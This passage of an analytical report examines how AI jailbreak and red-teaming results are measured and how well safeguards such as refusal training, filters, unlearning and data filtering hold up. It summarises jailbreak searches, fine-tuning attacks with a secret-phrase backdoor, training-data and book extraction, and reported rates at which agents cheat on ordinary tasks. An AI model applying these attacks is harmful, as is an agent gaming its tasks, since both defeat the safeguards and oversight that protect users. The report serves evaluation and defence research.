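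Davies calls time a rough measure, and a single result does leave the average time to success very uncertain. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour of work, one success after seven hours is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. Only repeated tests by different teams would narrow that range. In practice, the chance of success probably isn't constant, since a team learns as it works and keeps its tools for the next model.

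Expert hours also leave out the work that machines do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's testers used their own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it complied with a dangerous request it had first refused. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip, or about 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. An attacker with a data centre is a much greater threat than one who spends the same seven hours on a laptop.

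### What does a failed attack prove?

One successful attack proves that a defence can fail, if someone has checked the result. An attack may fail because the defence is strong, or because the attacker was unskilled, short of time or using methods meant for another system. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. It can only show that a serious effort failed to break the defence, so a failed attack is stronger evidence the more serious the effort was.

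FAR.AI's results for GPT-5.5 are hard to interpret. AISI found a universal jailbreak in the model in spring 2026. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. When Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 29 June 2026, they found no universal jailbreak in any domain. This may be because the updates fixed the problem or because static attacks were too weak to reveal it, and the result is consistent with both.

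If none of 1,000 randomly drawn combinations works, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of such combinations that do. If the sample represents all 100 million or more possible combinations, up to 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one.

Mistakes in grading can also make a defence look better than it is. FAR.AI used language models to grade the answers and had people check 600 of them. The automated graders wrongly reported success in 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If they missed successes at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score only about 62%, too low to count as universal. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows, although the large difference between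 the models would remain. A search program can cause the opposite error, because it may find attacks that the grader counts as successes even though they don't achieve the attacker's goal. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

A failed attack is still useful evidence. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that an amateur using public tricks will have a hard time against them, and the same tricks got past the safeguards of two competing models for less than $300. The zeros are weak evidence of how AISI's red team, or anyone else with similar skill, would do.

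### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much trouble it causes. Security researchers have long made this assumption so that a test measures the defence and not the limits of the person testing it. The assumption still allows for defences that rely on the amount of computing needed to break them, such as good encryption, which would take more computing to break than anyone has. But Nasr and colleagues see a great difference between that and a defence that attackers can break in 24 hours with a rented cluster of chips.

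UK AISI sees value in delaying misuse. Developing a model with any given ability becomes cheaper every year, so dangerous abilities will probably spread eventually, whatever the leading companies do. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay malicious people from easily using those abilities. Governments and companies can use this interval, which AISI calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software.

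OpenAI gives another reason to care about how much effort an attack takes. It expects that somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need help many times, with problems specific to their own work, so it worries less about one bad answer than about sustained access. Refusals, blocks and bans may then add up to a serious obstacle. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, but it helps explain why testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which would give an attacker repeated help.

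If a jailbreak takes a lot of work to find, whether that protects anyone depends on who has to do the work and how often. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and posts it online, and 1,000 people use it, the work averages about 25 seconds per user. If the developer notices and blocks it within a day, the next attacker has to start again. A developer can do this only for a model it runs itself, because it can't patch copies that people have downloaded.

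The cost of breaking a model matters less if the attacker can use another one. An attacker refused by Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, so money spent on defending the best-defended model provides limited protection while a similarly capable one costs $58 to break. Cost also matters less when an attack has to succeed only once. The competitor trying to get the contract from the office assistant needs just one email to work, and may gladly work on it for a week.

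Red teaming should assume that attackers have ample resources when a developer claims that a defence stops them, or when the harm is so severe that one successful attack would be intolerable. The resources an attack requires are a reasonable measure for choosing between imperfect safeguards, as long as the developer compares them with what the attacker stands to gain. A developer who reports that an attack took seven hours should say that the defence delayed the attacker.

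### What a red-teaming report has to state

A report should describe the simulated attacker as fully as a threat model does, and say when the testing stopped. Five facts matter most, and the two large experiments above differ on nearly all of them:

| What to state | Automated search by Nasr and colleagues | Random attacks by Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access: what the attacker could see and control | The system's responses and, for several filters, their confidence scores | The ordinary paid interface and the model's text responses |
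| Budget: how many tries, or how much time and computing | Up to 800 queries per scenario | 1,000 combinations, each first tried on 40 requests |
| Skill: who or what devised the attacks | A language model, set up by specialists | Chance, using techniques that specialists had prepared |
| Adaptation: whether the attack changed in response to the defence | Yes | No |
| Stopping rule: when the attacker gave up | After 800 queries without a success | When a combination failed on more than half of a domain's sample requests |

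Testers often get more access than criminals do. OpenAI gave AISI's team prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. An outsider without this access would probably need longer than AISI did. But a test of the model alone, such as OpenAI's own jailbreak tests of Astra, leaves out the filters that an outsider would also have to get past. A red-teaming report should therefore state which version was tested and which safeguards were switched on.

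The stopping rule is the detail testers most easily forget to report. A team that works until it succeeds can report how long the first jailbreak took, but a team that stops when its contract ends may report only that it found none. The two teams could be equally good and the systems they tested equally weak, but a reader who doesn't know when the second team stopped will think the system it tested is safer.

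## Do models that are safe in ordinary use also resist attack?

Failure rates from ordinary use and red-team reports are usually based on different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much protection an attack removes. To measure that, testers have to give the same system the same requests with and without the attack. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops standard AI tests, did this in October 2025 with a draft (v0.5) of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark.

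### The same 1,200 requests, plain and disguised

In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 requests from the consortium's existing safety benchmark, covering 12 kinds of hazard such as violent crime, hate and invasion of privacy. They sent each request to a system as written, and a language model labelled the answer "violating" or "non-violating". A program then rewrote every request with each of a set of publicly known jailbreak techniques, such as presenting it as a scene in a film or putting it into code. The same language model labelled the answers to the rewritten requests.

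The resilience gap is the share of acceptable answers to the plain requests minus the share under attack. If a system answers acceptably 80% of the time on plain requests and 60% under attack, its gap is 20 percentage points.

Across 39 text models, the average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Unacceptable answers therefore roughly doubled, from 20% to 40%. The drop varied with the kind of request:

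| Kind of request | Acceptable answers, plain | Acceptable answers, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Specialised advice, such as medical or legal | 84.9% | 64.6% | 20.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| All 12 kinds | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |

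Sexual content has the smallest gap of all 12 kinds, but also the lowest score both with and without attacks, so the models had less protection to lose. A buyer who chose a system by its resilience gap alone could pick the worse one, which is a good reason to publish both scores alongside the gap, as Goel and colleagues recommend.

MLCommons also converts each score to one of five grades by comparing it with a reference system. The thresholds in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that about 15% of the reference system's answers were unacceptable. A system is graded Good if its share of unacceptable answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's, and Poor if it is more than three times the reference system's. Under attack, 35 of the 39 systems received a lower grade, 29 by one step and six by two. No system scored better under attack.

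### Are the plain requests ordinary use?

Goel and colleagues call the first score "naïve safety" and associate it with a user who isn't attacking the system. But the 1,200 plain requests are hazardous. They are written in the voices of two kinds of user, one unsophisticated and one who knows the subject and asks explicitly. Asking a chatbot outright for help with a violent crime is misuse even without a jailbreak, though someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine may mean no harm.

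The first score therefore combines innocent use with misuse that makes no effort to get round a refusal, such as a fraudster simply asking for a scam letter. It doesn't mean that a fifth of everyday answers are harmful, because most everyday requests are nothing like the ones in the benchmark. It also doesn't measure accidents such as an assistant sending a contract to the wrong Chris. The benchmark compares plain requests with disguised ones, which is narrower than comparing accidents with attacks.

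### Does a drop show that the two properties are independent?

Goel and colleagues treat safety and jailbreak resistance as "independent characteristics" because developers often handle them separately and a system can be strong in one without being strong in the other. This is a sensible reason to give two grades, but the benchmark doesn't provide enough evidence to establish that the two are statistically independent.

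All 39 systems scored lower under attack, but this does not show that their ordinary scores and their scores under attack are independent. If every system had lost exactly 20 points, their order would have stayed the same, and a system's ordinary score would have perfectly predicted its score under attack.

A rank correlation would test the claim by comparing the order of the systems on the two scores. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Goel and colleagues didn't publish one. The grades are weak evidence of a positive relationship, because none of the three systems graded Very Good on plain requests fell to Poor, while five of those graded Good did, but three systems are too few to settle the matter. Those five lost more than 23 points each, and four other systems kept the same grade, so a system's ordinary grade is at best a rough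 predictor of how it will do under attack.

A second test looks at individual requests within one system. Imagine a system that gives acceptable answers to 960 of the 1,200 plain requests and to 720 of them after a jailbreak, for a gap of 20 points. The same totals can arise in very different ways:

| What the jailbreak changes | If it only does damage | If the two results are independent |
|---|---|---|
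| Acceptable answers that become unacceptable | 240 of 960 | 384 of 960 |
| Unacceptable answers that become acceptable | 0 of 240 | 144 of 240 |
| Acceptable answers under attack | 720 | 720 |

In the last column, 60% of the answers are acceptable under attack whether or not the plain answer was, so the plain result doesn't help predict the result under attack. A jailbreak can turn a bad answer into an acceptable one, for instance by confusing the model so much that it writes nonsense. Goel and colleagues describe changes in both directions as a sign that the two results are independent. They recorded the results for every request but don't report how many answers changed in each direction.

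Those counts would also need a control. Language models vary their answers and evaluators make mistakes, so some labels would change even if testers sent the same plain request twice. Only changes beyond that number would be due to the jailbreak.

Training experiments can also show whether the two kinds of protection are separate. WildTeaming, published in 2024 by a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots. The team used them to build a training set of 262,000 examples, some with plain requests and some with disguised ones, and trained models on different parts of it. Every part contributed to the best overall result, so neither kind of example could fully replace the other. The models are old now, but the experiment is still useful because the team varied the training deliberately, whereas the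 benchmark compares 39 finished systems that differ in many ways.

### Why the average attack is a poor guide to the worst one

MLCommons gives every jailbreak technique equal weight, but the techniques' effects differed greatly. All but one of those used on the text models cut at least one system's score by more than 30 points, and nearly all also raised at least one system's score. Goel and colleagues ran a smaller test of two techniques on five models that accept images. One of the techniques always worked on one model and never on another.

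An attacker will use whichever technique works. Suppose two techniques out of 20 each cut a system's score by 65 points and the other 18 each cut it by 15. The average drop is 20 points, but an attacker who tries them all will soon settle on one of the two that cut it by 65 points. Adding ten useless techniques to the test would reduce the average drop without making the system safer.

Goel and colleagues say that the benchmark doesn't assess risk and that results depend critically on the choice of techniques. They used only fixed, single-message attacks, and adaptive ones would probably have lowered the scores. The 60% therefore measures how the systems handle a particular set of known attacks.

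The choice of models also limits how widely the result applies. Goel and colleagues started from the 100 highest-ranked open-weight models on a public leaderboard, which anyone can download, and skipped any that didn't run easily. They withheld the models' names, so readers can't use the results to choose one. Readers also can't assume that a company's hosted chatbot, with its own filters and monitoring, would lose the same 20 points.

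### How much of the drop could be the evaluator's mistakes?

The evaluator's error rates are a more serious problem. It accepted 17.1% of the answers it should have rejected and rejected 29.7% of those it should have accepted. Goel and colleagues consider it good enough for a draft because its errors are stable and the grades are relative to a reference system. They also argue that using one evaluator for both scores makes them comparable.

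That argument works only if the evaluator makes the same errors on plain and disguised requests, and it can't have. With a false rejection rate of 29.7%, a system that gave only acceptable answers would score 70.3%, yet the average score on plain requests was 79.89%. This is probably because Goel and colleagues measured the error rates on 921 test items after applying the jailbreaks, and the evaluator was more accurate on plain requests.

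If so, part of the resilience gap comes from the evaluator. Let s be the true share of acceptable answers under attack. The evaluator accepts 70.3% of these and 17.1% of the rest, so the measured share is 0.703s + 0.171(1 − s). At these error rates, setting the measured share to 0.6007 gives s ≈ 0.81, slightly more than the measured score without any attack.

The true score on plain requests was probably also higher than the measured score. Nobody published error rates for plain text requests, but in the image test, the same evaluator model wrongly accepted 5.5% of bad answers to plain requests and wrongly rejected 9.0% of good ones. If those rates also applied to text, the true plain score would be about 87%, and the gap would be six points instead of 20.

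The estimate of the gap shouldn't change from 20 points to six, because the error rates come from small samples and must also vary between systems. They must vary because a perfect system with a false rejection rate of 29.7% would be graded no better than Fair under attack, yet at least two systems were graded Good. The calculation still shows that the size of the gap is very uncertain. Its direction is more certain, because all 39 systems moved the same way and other tests have repeatedly found that jailbreaks work. Measuring the size properly would require checking a sample of answers from both conditions and estimating the errors separately for each.

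### What happened to version 1.0?

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate evaluator and named results. In February it instead published a v0.7 methodology, which it states "is not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026).

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) write in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that an evaluator can be accurate overall but still misjudge particular kinds of attack. A low score might then reflect either a weak system or the evaluator's errors. They decided that publishing comparative results under these conditions could mislead people, and they want future versions to measure the evaluator's reliability separately for each family of attacks.

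Maple and colleagues also address the arbitrary mix of techniques. They classify attacks by how the wording manipulates the model, assign each prompt to exactly one category, and propose sampling from every major family. A tester could then report that a model resists encoded requests but complies with requests that falsely claim authority. Without such sampling, a rise in the score from one year to the next might mean only that the testers had chosen easier attacks.

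When MLCommons described its benchmarks in June 2026, its jailbreak benchmark was still at v0.5, a draft release, and version 1.0 doesn't appear to have come out by early December. The most widely supported attempt to score the same systems both in ordinary use and under attack is therefore still unfinished, with anonymous results for models from 2025.

### What do newer models' separate scores show?

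Developers publish separate results for ordinary use and for attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards contain two cases in which one kind of protection was strong or improving while the other got worse.

Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But the model handled some ordinary conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in the company's own app. Customers who build products on the model write their own instructions, so they might not get the same benefit.

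Anthropic reported in the card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Its resistance to prompt injection improved, according to a commentary on the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A customer who looked only at the prompt injection results would have expected the other results to improve too.

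These cases are better evidence against a single safety score than the MLCommons averages are, because the results moved in opposite directions. They don't show that one change caused the other, and the tests covered different subjects and products. Anthropic, for example, sent harmful requests to Mythos but looked for the most severe jailbreaks in Fable, which has stronger safeguards.

For models from several companies, an outside tester's results are easier to compare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, includes separate benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and cheating. In the cheating test, no one attacks the agent. It gets ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and testers count how often it exploits a loophole instead of doing the work. These are the results for three models released in November:

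| Model | Jailbreaks for chemical weapons, success per attempt | Jailbreaks for biological weapons, success per attempt | Cheating on ordinary tasks, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column. This fits the idea that a careful developer does well on both kinds of test, but two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. Two of the models also come from the same company. A correlation across all the models given both kinds of test would be much more informative.

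InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) (in English, *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors*) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An earlier Grok model was also the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's jailbreak test, which again suggests that cheating and vulnerability to jailbreaks can go together. If they do, a shared cause such as spending on safety would explain it, but a company could still neglect one of the two problems.

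### Separating misuse, injection and the agent's own errors

Someone other than the user can also attack an agent, and a comparison of plain and disguised requests doesn't test for this. OS-Harm, a benchmark that academic researchers released in 2025, covers this case. It gives an agent control of a simulated computer, with programs such as an email client and a web browser, and sets it 150 tasks. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, in others the material the agent works with contains a prompt injection, and in the rest the request is innocent but the agent could do damage by mistake.

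All the models in the original study carried out many of the harmful requests and were fairly vulnerable to the prompt injections, even though the injections were static. The models only occasionally took unsafe actions by mistake. A developer can use these three results to decide what to fix, since an agent that obeys a malicious user needs different changes from one that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

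The three groups contain different tasks, so subtracting one failure rate from another doesn't measure a resilience gap. Low failure rates can also be misleading if an agent is incompetent. An agent that tries to email a stolen file but can't find the "attach" button does no harm, but a later version that is better at using email may.

### Which comparisons are valid?

Some testers prefer to report safety as a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public evaluations with a fifth that tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreaks. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests. A single score helps customers compare dozens of models, but it can hide a gap between safety in ordinary use and resistance to attack. If the five parts counted equally, a model that scored 95% on the first four and 50% on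 the jailbreak test would get 86%, the same as a model that scored 86% on all five.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, because that is how a motivated attacker could use each of them. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get, but it doesn't show that the commercial models had better training, since their developers' filters may explain the difference.

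Other comparisons also depend on the question:

| Comparison | What it can show | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One system, with and without an attack | How much protection that attack removes | The requests are the same, and the evaluator's errors are known for both conditions |
| Two versions of a model under the same attacks | Whether the new version resists those attacks better | The developer didn't train the new version on the test |
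| Two systems' resilience gaps | Which lost more protection | Readers also see the starting scores |
| Scores in two companies' system cards | Which model did better | Both companies ran the same test with the same settings |
| One system's accident rate and its attack success rate | Which threat is likely to cause more harm | Someone has estimated the amount of use, the number of attempts and the severity of each failure |

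Similar failure rates can carry very different risks in ordinary use and under attack. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of ordinary runs and complied with 1.4% of jailbreak attempts concerning chemical weapons. At those rates, a company that runs 1,000 ordinary tasks should expect about eight cases of cheating, many of them minor. An attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 76% chance of at least one success, possibly with much worse consequences.

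The developer of an office assistant could compare accidents and attacks more cleanly by running the same tasks twice. It would give the assistant 1,000 ordinary tasks drawn from real work, repeat them with an instruction hidden in one of the emails, and record who received each confidential file. Suppose three files go to the wrong colleague in each run, and another 40 go to the attacker in the second. The developer can attribute the 40 to the attack and the three to ordinary confusion over names, and can test a fix for either problem on the same tasks.

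## Which safety measures work against accidents, attackers or both?

Researchers can test an individual safety measure, not just a whole system, by running the same tasks with and without an attack. They have seldom done this, so most of the evidence on individual measures comes from separate studies of different models.

### A broken defence that made image classifiers steadier

Qi and colleagues' precedent for judging measures twice was adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a way of training image classifiers to resist attacks. A classifier gives every possible label a score, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest score. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced the idea of showing the classifier an ordinary image and a copy altered to fool it, and penalising any difference between the two sets of scores. Training minimises L(x) + λD(f(x), f(x′)), where L(x) is the error on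 the ordinary image x, x′ is the altered copy, f gives the scores, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight given to that distance.

The developers of adversarial logit pairing (ALP) reported that their classifier still labelled 27.9% of images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) cut this accuracy to 0.6% and got the classifier to give the label they wanted 98.6% of the time. They did this mostly by searching longer for changes that would fool the classifier. The developers' test refined each attack 20 times, and accuracy fell sharply when Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 100. ALP had slowed the search but not prevented it from succeeding. The developers replied that their figures came from other models,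 which they had not released.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested ALP without an attacker. They turned each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames with slight noise, blur, snow, tilting or other disturbances, and counted how often the classifier's top label changed. With ALP, it changed 41% less often, and a measure of how much the top five labels shuffled fell by 40%.

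These figures measure steadiness, not accuracy, so a classifier that calls a cat a dog in every frame counts as perfectly steady. Engstrom and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained on the full ImageNet collection, while Hendrycks and Dietterich used one for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version. ALP is good evidence that a broken defence can still be useful, but the two studies didn't test the same system under both conditions.

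### Refusal training and content filters

Refusal training and content filters would not stop the careless assistant from deleting the signed contract, because a request to clear out old drafts is legitimate. When there is no attack, these measures mostly prevent harm from people who openly ask for something dangerous.

Refusal training can work well against plainly harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, sent 330 such requests to each of two chatbots. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an answer with the worst harmfulness rating to 1.8% of them, and Llama 2 to 0.3%. Some models do much worse. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, scored models from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly they answered harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, scored 0.64 before any tampering.

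Jailbreaks remove part of this protection, as the MLCommons test of 39 models and the adaptive attacks on 12 published defences showed.

Filters also vary in how much harmful material they catch, even when nobody tries to get past them. In 2023 OpenAI already screened the examples that customers uploaded to train its models. Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests and their answers through three ready-made filters, which flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4, given a written policy and grading instructions, flagged all 100 examples. A company that had accidentally included such examples in its training data would have learned of the mistake from GPT-4, but probably not from the ready-made filters.

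The researchers then wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to obey every instruction. None of the filters, including GPT-4, flagged any of them, although the best filter had caught every openly harmful example. After training on these ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 87.3% of harmful requests. The models are now outdated, but the experiment shows why a filter's score on openly harmful material is a poor measure of how well it works against an attacker who knows it is there.

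### How long does safety training last?

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples so that it does a particular job better. This can weaken its safety training even when every example is harmless. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the two chatbots on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions, and separately on a few harmful examples. This table gives the share of the 330 harmful requests that got the worst kind of answer:

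| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. The accident is serious, but the attack does far more damage with much less data. Its ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to use.

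Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helps against both accidents and attackers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 500 such examples to Alpaca cut the rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 100 to the 100 harmful examples cut it from 91.8% to 23.0%. But this works against an attacker only if the provider runs the training and can insist on the extra examples, since anyone who has downloaded a model can leave them out.

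A company can also test its model again after fine-tuning. This works well when an honest company is checking its own work, but poorly when a dishonest customer did the fine-tuning. Retesting would have caught the damage from Alpaca, but it would have missed an attack that Qi and colleagues devised, in which the model behaved badly only when a request included a secret phrase. The altered model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests, close to the original model's, and 63.3% on requests with the phrase.

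More recent defences try to make safety training hard to remove. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models and scored accidental and malicious fine-tuning separately. One defence, CRL, trains the model to keep its internal responses to harmful and harmless text apart. On the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, CRL lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the score was 0.85 with or without CRL.

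The figures for harmless fine-tuning probably overstate the usual damage. For each method and model, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Choosing the most harmful result makes sense when testing against an attacker, who can try 40 times. But a company that fine-tunes a model once, with ordinary settings, should usually do less damage.

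The strength of the attack also matters. In a weaker version, 2% of the training data was harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps, which is fairly close to an accident in which a company overlooks a few bad examples. Against this version, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor the other defence in this comparison got the score below 0.82 on any model. In the main test, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models, and early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger size doesn't help.

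Harmless data can also be used to attack a model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains a model to answer innocent questions it wrongly refuses, and examines when this willingness spreads to harmful requests. A developer might do the same training to make a model less annoying, while an attacker might do it to get past a filter that looks for harmful examples. The data would look identical, so the provider has to test the resulting model whoever the customer is.

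### Copying from training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include private details or copyrighted work. Developers try to stop models from repeating this text by training them to behave as helpful assistants, instructing them to be original, and blocking answers that match known text.

ChatGPT's assistant training made text memorised from its training data harder to extract but didn't remove it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model under existing extraction methods. They then found a way to make it stop responding as an assistant, after which it produced memorised text 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

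Ordinary users also get copied text, in smaller pieces. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models 3,696 everyday writing prompts, such as requests for a travel blog or a letter of recommendation. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters that matched the models' output. These strings made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. People writing short stories or explanations for the same prompts copied less, and more than half of them had no match.

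These percentages can't be compared directly with those from the 2023 attack, which counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. A 50-character match may just be a stock phrase. Longer matches are a better sign of memorisation, but they were rare: about 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At that last rate, a service that writes ten million answers a day would still produce about 1,000 answers with matches that long every day, without anyone trying to extract them.

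An instruction not to copy existing text lowered the average for Llama 3.1 from about 16% to about 6%, but models still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 or 700 characters. A better average can therefore leave rare, serious accidents in place, so developers have to measure these separately even when no attacker is involved.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and kept asking for more. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

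| Model | Attempts at a jailbreak | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Claude's safeguards stopped the plain request but failed completely once the jailbreak worked, whereas GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude would rank above Gemini on plain requests alone, but below it on the amount recovered. The table doesn't establish a general ranking, because it reports one run per model with different settings. Ahmed and colleagues also chose mostly books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised, and most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%.

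If a filter blocks only text that exactly matches the training data, an attacker can learn whether a document was in that data by seeing whether the filter blocks it. Aerni and colleagues noticed such blocks in Google's and OpenAI's services and warned of this leak.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge. In circuit breaking, for example, developers show the model dangerous text and push its internal activity away from the pattern the text used to produce, while keeping its activity on ordinary text steady.

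*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using biology questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Circuit breaking worked well under normal questioning. The model did badly on these questions but lost little general knowledge.

A multiple-choice test like this can give a misleading measure of what a model has forgotten. The original test had four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together.

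Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. A company could therefore unknowingly restore the model's knowledge of biological weapons while training it to write better encyclopedia articles.

Unlearned knowledge is even easier to recover deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo existing unlearning methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that a model that had never learned the material was about ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than one treated with a leading unlearning method. The usual explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge more than it erases it. Unlearning is still useful when the developer hosts the model and nobody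 else can retrain it, though an attacker can keep trying different prompts.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Data filtering removes dangerous text before training, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for suspicious terms. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the total. Their milder filter used a small classifier to recheck some of those documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

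Filtering held up much better than unlearning. The filtered models did poorly on the dangerous questions, kept their general abilities, and didn't change after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the material the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the models' knowledge of biology. Their largest models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Someone training on unfiltered text could have matched those models' grasp of medical writing with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.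 The advantage grew with the size of the model, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold at the scale of leading models.

Neither result rules out a successful attack. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many people could afford to rent. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins left out. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models required more computing. Filtering is therefore weakest when the attacker can easily obtain the material that the developer removed.

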